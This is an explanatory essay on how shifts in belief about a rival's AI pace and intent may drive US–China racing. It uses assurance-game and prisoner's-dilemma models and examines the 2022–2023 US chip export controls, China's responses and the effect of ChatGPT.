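# Expectation Shocks in US–China AI Competition since ChatGPT

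## How a change of belief can start a race

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and officials in each country watch the other's progress closely. Their view is limited because companies work on their best models for months before outsiders can try them, and neither government publishes its full plans for the technology. Americans and Chinese therefore act on guesses about each other, and a guess can last for years until a public event overturns it. Events that have done this since late 2022 include American restrictions on chip sales, the release of ChatGPT, and the appearance of Chinese models that were stronger than most Americans expected.

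An expectation shock is an event that quickly changes what one side believes about its rival's pace or intent. Beliefs about pace concern how capable the rival's AI is and how fast it is improving. Beliefs about intent concern whether the rival is racing, holding back, or trying to hold the other side down. An American official may know exactly how well a Chinese model scores on a test without knowing whether anyone in the Chinese government asked for the model. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) covers both kinds of doubt with the term "mistrust", defined as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. The paper distinguishes this from misperception (seeing the adversary's actions imperfectly) and misunderstanding (not knowing what the adversary believes).

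Racing means speeding up AI development to get ahead of a rival while giving up some caution or cooperation. A company that improves its product because customers will pay for it is only competing, but it is racing if it drops a safety test to stay ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which a state races to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) only if the wish to get there first is the main motive for its conduct on advanced AI. A state can therefore race in the broad sense for military or commercial reasons without racing to AGI.

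### The assurance game

Why should a belief about a rival change what a government does? Suppose two governments each choose between restraint and racing, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The payoffs to one of them look like this, and the other faces the same table:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but there are reasons for their order. If both sides show restraint, both get the benefits of AI and have time to make it safe. A side that races alone gains a lead, but the risk of accidents outweighs the lead's value. If both race, they share the risk and neither gets far ahead. Showing restraint alone is the worst result, because the rival takes the lead and imposes the risk anyway.

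Both governments prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a race, because in either case neither government gains by switching on its own.

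How sure must a government be? Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Then:

- restraint is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. This is true when *p* is at least 2/3, which is called the restraint threshold. A government that sees a 60% chance of its rival holding back therefore still does better by racing.

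Suppose a government is 75% confident of its rival's restraint, which is odds of 3 to 1. It then observes a signal, an event from which it can infer something about the rival. This signal is twice as likely to come from a racer as from a restrained state, so the government halves its odds of restraint, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. The odds fall to 3 to 2, or 60%, which is below the threshold, and the government switches to racing. A second government, which started at 90%, sees the same signal and applies the rule just as correctly. Its odds were 9 to 1 and fall to 9 to 2, or about 82%, so it does not switch.

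The strength of a reaction is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The reaction also depends on how close a decision-maker already was to the threshold, so a weak signal can change one decision-maker's course while a strong signal leaves another's unchanged. Signals also add up. The government that began at 90% would fall to about 69% after a second event of the same strength and to about 53% after a third, at which point it too would race. This holds only if the events are independent, so ten newspaper articles about one Chinese model count as one signal.

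The rival can see the first state switch to racing. Suppose a racing state is ten times as likely as a restrained one to launch a crash programme. A rival that was 90% confident of the other side's restraint becomes only 47% confident after seeing such a programme, and races too. Two governments that both wanted restraint are then racing, even though the event that prompted the first switch was only mild evidence of anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this as a reason to be wary of the claim that the other side is bound to race, since acting on the claim changes the incentives the rival perceives and may make a false belief true.

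This reasoning depends on the figure "twice as likely", which in practice a government has to estimate by asking how often a restrained rival would have done the same thing. A Chinese firm with a good new model will probably release it whether or not the Chinese state is racing. If so, the release is evidence of China's pace but almost no evidence of the state's intent. Mistaking evidence of pace for evidence of intent is probably the easiest error to make after an expectation shock.

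### What news about pace does

News about pace can change the payoffs without changing *p*. Suppose a government comes to think that a decisive lead is within reach, and the value it places on racing alone rises from 3 to, say, 3.5. Racing then has an expected value of 2 + 1.5*p*, and the threshold rises to 80%. The government that was 75% confident that its rival would show restraint now races, although it has learned nothing new about the rival's intentions.

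The threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is what racing gains over restraint if the rival races (2 in the table) and *b* is what restraint gains over racing if the rival restrains (1 in the table). A leading government may discover that its rival is closer behind than it had thought. Restraining alone then looks more dangerous, because the rival could win. If the payoff to restraining alone drops from 0 to −1, the threshold rises to 75%. But the same discovery also makes a decisive lead look less attainable. If the payoff to racing alone drops from 3 to 2.5, that change by itself lowers the threshold to 57%. Together, the two changes leave the threshold at two-thirds, where it started, so theory alone does not settle whether news of a strong rival should make a country race harder.

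Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find a similar ambiguity with a fuller model. Their states race to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology, and each divides its effort between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hit everyone. When states learn each other's true capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically to win if they find they are close. Overestimating a rival can also lead a state to put too much into capability, and in their summary Emery-Xu and colleagues warn of actors who enter a dangerous arms race because they wrongly believe they are behind.

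Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find near-parity dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or race for it. They assign racing a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. They then vary the gap between the states, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control of the technology, and find four possible situations. In one, both states pause whatever the other does, and in another, only the leader pauses. A third, which they call "trust", is an assurance game. In the last, "preemption", a mutual race is the only stable outcome, and this situation predominates when the two states are nearly level. A belief about pace can therefore change which game the states are playing, as well as shifting the threshold.

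### When beliefs about intent stop mattering

If the payoff to racing alone rises again, from 3.5 to 4.5, racing beats restraint whether the rival holds back (4.5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). A government would then race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Signals about the rival's intentions would therefore not change a government's choice.

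Some writers hold that AI is like this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, each economy's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries, and adding one could make restraint worthwhile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that falling months behind might mean never catching up, and that any arms control agreement would be too easy to break out of. The commentator Hunter Ash has claimed that deterrence fails for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

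The best-known formal treatment is more guarded than its title. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the country that did not has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war between great powers. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

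(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, of the same kind as the assurance game above, when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not, before counting the risk.

Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost *c* is 1, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. If it is 3, both can hold back, provided each is confident enough that the other will too. The paper does not state how much confidence is enough, but its payoffs imply a threshold equal to the gain from accelerating alone divided by *c*, which is again 2/3 here. A reader can therefore treat the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game as two ranges of this ratio. As the gain approaches the shared cost, the confidence needed for restraint rises toward 100%,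 and once the gain exceeds the cost, no level of confidence is enough.

Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Restraint can last in this version even when the gain exceeds the cost, if steady development yields more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to come soon. News that AGI is near removes this reason for restraint, whichever country the news comes from. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until the two sides have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Their model assumes, as they acknowledge, that both countries have the same information and the same view of the stakes, which limits its use for studying expectation shocks.

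*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Even in this game, adding cumulative risks such as misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) could create conditions for cooperation.

The opposing camp emphasises the shared danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats itself, and calls the situation a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. These payoffs put the restraint threshold, the lowest confidence in a rival's restraint at which a government should restrain itself, at one in nine, or about 11%.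 An event could lower a government's confidence from 75% to that threshold only if it were 24 times as likely to come from a racing rival as from a restrained one, and hardly any single event is. If the payoffs are about right, a well-informed government could continue to restrain itself through most expectation shocks.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, calculates when a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The crossover depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 10%. Ash's figure of more than 50% is right only for someone who thinks doom is less bad than winning is good. Fear of losing to the other side does not change the crossover, but it raises the restraint threshold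 and so can make trust much harder to achieve.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing. They lower the value of mutual racing because of the catastrophic risks. They also lower the value of racing alone to that of mutual restraint, since a winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Even with these payoffs, a government in any doubt about whether its rival will race would still race, because racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that a state can influence whether its rival races, through cooperation or deterrence and by not racing itself.

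Nobody has measured the payoffs, which exist only in the minds of a few leaders, so neither camp can prove its point from the model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) probably offers the most useful way to reconcile the two views. In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its pace alone. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and what each firm expects of the other can determine which one occurs. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies but think it may apply to the United States and China.

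Secrecy makes restraint harder in the model. If outsiders learn of a firm's progress only after a lag, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by abandoning restraint. Secrecy also lets a release come as a shock, since the public learns of months of work in one day.

If the prisoner's dilemma describes the competition correctly, governments will race in any case, and news about the other side's intentions should not change what they do. If the assurance game is the correct model, such news should sometimes change their behavior.

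### How to tell whether an event changed anything

To find out whether a change of belief started a race, one first has to reconstruct what people believed before the event, preferably from what they wrote at the time, because many will later say they saw it coming. One then has to establish what observers saw, as distinct from how commentators interpreted it, and who changed their minds. These beliefs belong to investors, ministers, generals and laboratory heads, not to "China" or "America" as a whole, and an event can astonish one group when another has known about it for months. The remaining questions are what those people did next and, hardest to answer, whether they would have done it anyway. A ministry that announces a large fund three weeks after a foreign product launch almost certainly drafted the plan earlier, and the launch may have changed little except how the ministry presented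 it.

Share prices are the fastest evidence that beliefs have changed. The time of each trade is recorded, and investors have money at stake. But share prices reflect investors' guesses about profits. If an American chipmaker's shares fall after a Chinese AI release, investors may expect customers to need fewer chips, which is different from believing that China has caught up. Nor is the fall direct evidence of what Beijing intends.

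Official statements come from the people whose beliefs matter most, but those people have reasons to slant what they say. Warning of a foreign threat helps to win a budget or defeat a regulation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that much of the lobbying behind American talk of an AI race comes from the technology industry. They compare it with past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign danger. Reassuring statements can mislead in the other direction. Katzke and Futerman consider a public promise to cooperate a relatively weak commitment, because a state that breaks it loses only some credibility.

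Spending and other conduct are harder to fake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight (their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them). Rendall and colleagues look at secrecy and trade, and take Washington's repeated loosening of its chip restrictions as a sign that it has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. But conduct can have several causes, and it lags behind belief. A new data centre may serve banks, hospitals or an army, and budgets usually reflect what people believed a year or more earlier.

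Published texts, such as policy papers, newspaper columns and technical articles, can show the reasoning behind a belief, which prices and budgets cannot. They also let readers compare what the same author wrote before and after an event. But the people who publish seldom make the decisions. Chinese authors write under censorship, and American readers mostly see only the Chinese writing that someone chose to translate. A belief shift is most credible when a text, a price and a later decision all indicate the same change, and when the decision departs from plans made before the event.

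The main events, in order, are these:

- 7 October 2022: the US government imposes export controls (rules that require a licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad) on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- 30 November 2022: the American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2024: a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommends a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.
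- January 2025: models from the Chinese company DeepSeek draw worldwide attention.
- July 2026: the Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.

American officials imposed the chip controls on China's AI industry almost eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT, which made most of the world take notice of AI. When Chinese readers saw the news about ChatGPT, they already knew that Washington was trying to hold down their country's chip supply.

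## The October 2022 chip export controls

Before 2022, the United States aimed to keep its chip technology a set distance ahead of China's. Officials restricted the newest chips and chipmaking machines, and relaxed the limits on older ones as American firms brought out better products. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to a technology policy group on 16 September, Sullivan called this a "sliding scale" under which America needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". Chinese companies could plan around this policy because a chip they couldn't buy one year would probably be on sale to them a few years later.

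Sullivan then abandoned the goal of a two-generation lead. He argued that advanced logic and memory chips were so basic to other technologies that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The old goal had let Washington tolerate Chinese progress as long as American firms progressed too, but under the new one every Chinese advance counted as a loss, even one with no military use. Sullivan added that the technology restrictions on Russia that year had shown that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and weaken their forces over time. He also described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", so the White House had already reached a conclusion about Chinese intent.

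*Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a trade column from the Washington-based Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described some of Sullivan's speech as "old, even well-worn" and some as new. Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule that put the new part into practice.

### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, set out the terms in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), dated 7 October. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two thresholds. The first was a computing power of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second meets this threshold exactly. The second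 was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The second test, which measured the speed of a chip's links to other chips, targeted chips for large AI systems. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that share the work and constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. A powerful chip in a games console works alone and does not need fast links, so it remained legal to export. Officials would review licence applications with a presumption of denial, which made the licence requirement a ban in practice.

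The limits on chipmaking were at least as important. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) explained, they covered factories in China that made any of these:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better (a smaller number means a more advanced process)
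- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

American suppliers needed a licence to send such a factory anything under US export jurisdiction. Chinese-owned factories again faced a presumption of refusal, while officials would judge foreign-owned ones case by case.

The rule also required "US persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China, even if none of the machines or parts were American. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, wrote a year later in *All In* that this set off an overnight scramble for licences at the Chinese factories of Samsung, SK Hynix and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

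The rule also reached goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that depends on American equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on such equipment, so a Chinese company could not design a powerful AI chip at home and have it made in Taiwan. The restriction covered a wider range of foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputing centres and military-linked universities as well as commercial AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek.

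The Bureau deliberately gave companies little notice. The tool restrictions took effect on the day of the announcement and the chip restrictions two weeks later. Companies later complained that they had had no time to prepare, and the Bureau replied in its 2023 revision of the rule that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Leading Chinese chipmakers lost $7.7 billion in market value on the Monday after the announcement, according to *China News*, a digest of press reports (China Research Group, 2022). Investors had evidently not expected such broad restrictions.

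### The A800, the H800 and the 2023 update

A chip escaped the rule if it fell short on either test, and Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, lowered its performance on the one that required the smaller sacrifice. The Commerce Department had already warned Nvidia in late August that its A100 chip would need a licence. By early November, Chinese server makers were advertising a substitute, the A800. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that the A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. An industry analyst told Lee that it looked like a repackaged A100. Nvidia had estimated that the restrictions put about $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter.

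Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had its link speed cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, as engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The H800 was also weaker at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI. The engineers worked around the slow links by not splitting single calculations across several chips during training, which would have needed constant traffic between them, and by scheduling the remaining traffic to run while the chips were computing. They trained the model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The report later became part of a dispute over whether the controls had failed.

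On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, so a computing score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip. It also restricted chips with scores as low as 1,600 if they had at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of silicon. Without this density test, a company could have cut a banned chip in half and sold twice as many.

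Rhodium Group gives the A100's area as 826 square millimetres and its density as 6.04. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 4,990.

| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 4,990 | 600 | 6.04 | licence | licence |
| A800 | about 4,990 | 400 | 6.04 | no licence | licence |
| Half an A100 (imaginary) | about 2,495 | 600 | 6.04 | no licence | licence |

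Exporters of somewhat weaker data-centre chips had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security before shipping them, and the Bureau had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* added that the licence requirement would apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they bought their chips. The Commerce Department also blacklisted two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries.

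In a filing that day, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the chips that now needed licences, but said it expected little short-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was strong. The new rules were to take effect after 30 days. A week later, the government told Nvidia that they applied to its chips immediately (Fortune, 2023).

For a year, a Chinese buyer could reasonably suppose that Washington had set the threshold deliberately and would accept Chinese AI companies using slightly weaker chips such as the A800. The 2023 update ended that expectation. The Bureau explained that it had learned that chips below the threshold could train AI models nearly as well as those above it. Rhodium Group took the update to mean that chip companies should not bother designing a powerful chip for China, because the rules would eventually be extended to cover it.

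### Two readings of American intent

American officials presented the controls as a military measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the 2022 rule that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to track its citizens. When the update came out a year later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo still spoke of a "clear focus on military applications".

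The Chinese government saw the controls as an attempt to hold China down. Within a day of the announcement, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said America was acting "out of the need to maintain its sci-tech hegemony" (The Independent). Officials and experts quoted in the state-owned China Daily called the rule part of a "well-calculated and systematic push to contain China's rise in technology". On 13 October, asked about American plans to keep a competitive edge, Mao warned against a "Cold War zero-sum mentality" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022*, 2022). The next day she promised to work with other countries against "bullying practices" in technology (Xinhua, *China to work with intl community to oppose protectionism, bullying practices*, 2022).

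Sullivan's speech soon became part of this case. In late November, the website of the state broadcaster CGTN ran a commentary by the British writer Lamb (2022), who discussed the speech together with Biden's new National Security Strategy and said the strategy reflected a Cold War mentality. Chinese officials had their own reasons to talk this way, since it is easier to blame industrial trouble on a foreign campaign against China than on domestic failure.

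Gregory Allen of CSIS supported the controls, and his account of them as a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" makes the Chinese reaction easy to understand. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) describes four "chokeholds" that work only in combination. The first cuts off China's supply of high-end AI chips. When news of the first restrictions on Nvidia came out in September, critics had objected that this alone would hand Nvidia's customers to Chinese chip designers. The second therefore denies those designers American design software and the use of foreign factories. The third stops Chinese factories from buying the American machines they would need to make the chips instead, and the fourth keeps American components from any Chinese firm trying to build such machines.

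Allen thought the controls broke with past policy for two reasons. First, they applied to all of China rather than only its military. Earlier US controls had tried to separate the military from the civilian economy, and had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's military supercomputer centres, but the centres kept obtaining them through shell companies. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to give its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. The Biden administration concluded that it could keep chips from the military only by keeping them from everyone in China. Second, Allen inferred that Washington wanted to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached, rather than only slow its progress. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022,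 and the controls denied equipment to that production line, including older equipment.

The provisions were too narrow to support the claim that Washington was trying to contain China's whole economy. Consumer chips remained legal, as did most equipment for making the older chips used in cars and washing machines. Allen contrasted these narrow targets with the restrictions on Russia, which were meant to cause a recession. But a purely military explanation does not fit well either. The memory-chip limits affected YMTC, which Apple had been considering as an iPhone supplier, and in the 2022 rule the Bureau cited China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 as one of its reasons for concern.

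American law blurs the distinction further. Under the 2018 export control statute, which the Bureau of Industry and Security cited in its update, national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. An official who accepts that definition can limit a rival's civilian industry and sincerely call it defence. The evidence best fits an intention between the two accounts, which was to hold back China's most advanced computing, including civilian uses, while leaving most of its economy alone.

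### Why the rule moved beliefs more than the speech

Any administration that wants to look tough on China can give a speech like Sullivan's. It gives up almost nothing by doing so, and the next speaker can quietly drop the idea. The rule, by contrast, cost American companies revenue, annoyed South Korea and Taiwan, and invited retaliation. Because it was public, the White House could not withdraw it without visibly backing down.

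A costly signal is informative only if a government with milder intentions would have been less willing to send it. For example, a Chinese official might start out 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that Washington only wants to keep chips away from the Chinese army. If a government bent on holding back all advanced Chinese computing is one and a half times as likely to give Sullivan's speech as one with the narrower aim, the speech lowers the official's confidence to about 73%. If, after giving the speech, the government with the broader aim is also four times as likely to issue the October rule, the rule lowers that confidence to 40%.

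Allen's history casts doubt on the assumption that the rule was four times as likely to come from the more hostile government. If narrower controls had failed since 2015, a government concerned only with the Chinese army might also have chosen a general ban. If that makes the rule only one and a half times as likely to come from the more hostile government, the official still gives the narrow aim a 64% chance. How much a Chinese reader should have learned from the rule therefore depends on whether a narrower one could have worked, and Chinese readers had little reason to give Washington the benefit of the doubt on that point.

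The rule was better evidence that the United States wanted to hold China back than that it was racing. It did not speed up any American laboratory or relax any safety test. A government can hold back a rival because it is racing or because it hopes to stay ahead without racing, and the Chinese government could not tell from the rule which motive was behind it.

### China's countermeasures

The main Chinese measures that followed were spread over two years.

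| Date | Measure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2022 | China files a complaint against the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) | The October 2022 rule |
| 21 May 2023 | Regulators tell operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron | A security review opened in March |
| 3 July 2023 | Exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, will need licences from August | Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, announced in June |
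| 20 October 2023 | Exporters of certain kinds of graphite, a battery material, will need licences | The American update of 17 October |
| May 2024 | The state sets up a third national chip fund, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Earlier funds in 2014 and 2019 |
| 3 December 2024 | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New American chip controls the day before |

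The WTO complaint had little chance of changing American policy. Washington treats such measures as national security matters that trade judges may not review, and the organisation's appeals body had stopped working in 2019. The complaint was useful mainly as a public accusation that America was breaking the rules. The Micron decision hurt an American company and did only modest harm to China, since buyers could turn to Korean or Chinese memory chips. The metal controls showed that China could also restrict supplies that other countries depended on.

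These measures were meant to make the controls expensive for America, and they did nothing to speed up Chinese AI. By October 2023, with the first mineral controls and the Micron decision already in force, Rhodium Group judged that Chinese retaliation had done little to soften American restrictions.

Timing suggests roughly which measures the controls prompted. The graphite licences came three days after the American update, and the December 2024 ban came one day after new controls. Officials must have drafted both in advance, but very probably timed them as a reply. The chip funds look more like an existing programme, since the state had launched one every five years, though the controls may have increased the size of the third. The first fund was worth about 139 billion yuan and the second about 204 billion, an increase of 47%. The same growth would have made the third about 300 billion,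 so by this crude estimate the controls and everything else that changed after 2019 account for the other 44 billion of its 344 billion yuan.

In his speech to the Communist Party congress on 16 October 2022, nine days after the American rule, Xi Jinping called on China to win the battle for key technologies. The call was not simply a response to the rule, though it sounded like one. Party officials had been drafting the speech for months, and the five-year plan of 2021 had already made technological self-reliance a national priority.

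### Whether the controls provoked racing

Critics argue that the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Before the rule, Nvidia accounted for about 95% of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate Allen cites. Chinese engineers wrote their programs for Nvidia's CUDA software, and Chinese chip designers could not win enough orders to pay for better products. Once Nvidia could no longer legally sell its best chips in China, in this view, Chinese AI companies had a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers and help them improve their chips. Rhodium Group noted a related complaint that American restrictions on chipmaking machines might speed up Chinese innovation.

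Defenders of the controls reply that China was already trying to free itself from American chips. The first national chip fund dates from 2014, and in 2015 Beijing set targets for domestic chip production in its Made in China 2025 plan. Allen found more recent signs in the months before the rule, when Chinese factories were buying chipmaking equipment far beyond their normal needs. Huawei had announced a plan for chips designed and made entirely in China, and the city of Shenzhen was subsidising companies that chose Chinese chip-design software.

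This reply is right about the drive as a whole, but some of its evidence is weaker than it seems. The factories were hoarding equipment because they expected more American controls, and Huawei had turned to Chinese suppliers because Washington had cut it off from foreign ones in 2019 and 2020. Both efforts came before October 2022 but after other American restrictions. Only the plans of 2014 and 2015 clearly predate the series of American measures that began in the late 2010s.

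The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence of the rule's effect on demand than the government's plans. In March 2023, five months after the rule, the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. They kept buying a good American chip while they could still get one. The first rule therefore did less to redirect Chinese demand than critics suggest, and the push toward Chinese chips probably became much stronger after the 2023 update removed the legal substitutes.

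Chinese suppliers were not ready to replace Nvidia at that point. Huawei impressed many observers in August 2023 by releasing a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, but AI chips are much harder to make than phone chips because they are larger. In Rhodium Group's example, 20 random defects on a silicon wafer ruin 20 chips, which leaves 97% usable if the wafer holds 600 phone chips but only 70% if it holds 66 chips the size of an A100.

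Even if the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, that would not show they provoked an AI race, because a country may build chip factories so that its banks, phone makers and car companies do not depend on a hostile supplier. We would need evidence that the controls led Chinese leaders to push AI development harder or care less about its dangers, and China's countermeasures up to 2024 do not provide that evidence.

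In theory, the controls could have discouraged racing. A country short of chips has less chance of winning, so racing alone is worth less to it. If that payoff falls from 3 to 2 in the assurance game described earlier, the restraint threshold falls from two-thirds to one half. A Chinese government that was 60% confident of American restraint would then hold back where it would previously have raced. But the controls also damaged that confidence and made dependence on American goodwill look more dangerous. Nobody knows which effect was larger. The evidence shows at most that the controls made an existing chip programme more urgent and, after 2023, brought it more customers. They also greatly weakened the case of Chinese officials who favoured relying on American technology.

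### How ChatGPT changed the meaning of the controls

When the rule appeared, few people outside the field had used a large language model. The Bureau warned of supercomputers, missiles, nuclear weapons and surveillance cameras. By March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Reuters was describing the banned chips as crucial for building systems like it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was promising Chinese start-ups that they could train language models on Nvidia chips through Chinese cloud companies.

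American officials changed their language too. In the 2023 update, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred to "frontier" AI and large "foundation models", general-purpose systems like those behind ChatGPT. It feared these would improve weapons and military planning. It also asked cloud companies for advice on further rules, because Chinese firms were reportedly using restricted chips in data centres abroad.

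The officials who wrote the rule could not have known how the public would respond to ChatGPT, which did not yet exist. But a Chinese reader looking back from 2023 could easily conclude that Washington had foreseen it and cut off the necessary chips just in time. That suspicion had some basis, since the rule used link speed to identify chips for training large models, and Allen had written in October 2022 that the administration "believes the hype" about AI. American intentions had probably changed little between the rule and ChatGPT's release, but the apparent value of what China stood to lose had risen, because it now included a technology that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

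## ChatGPT's release and China's view of American progress

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, many people in both countries believed that China was level with the United States in AI or soon would be. In 2017 the Chinese government had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and by some measures it was on course. Chinese companies did better than American ones in areas such as facial recognition (Che, *OpenAI's ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago*). Chinese researchers published at least as many AI papers as Americans did, and experts argued that China's huge population would provide more personal data for training AI (Gordon, 2023, *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up*).

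American officials had been warning about China's progress in AI for some time. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, led a commission on AI and national security that reported to Congress in March 2021. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* added that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change.

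Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, went further that October and called the race "already over", according to DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). He soon explained that he had never said America had lost, only that it would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up, as quoted in Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021). The people giving these warnings wanted Washington to change course. Schmidt and Work were asking for $40 billion in research money, and Chaillan had resigned in protest at the slow pace of military technology.

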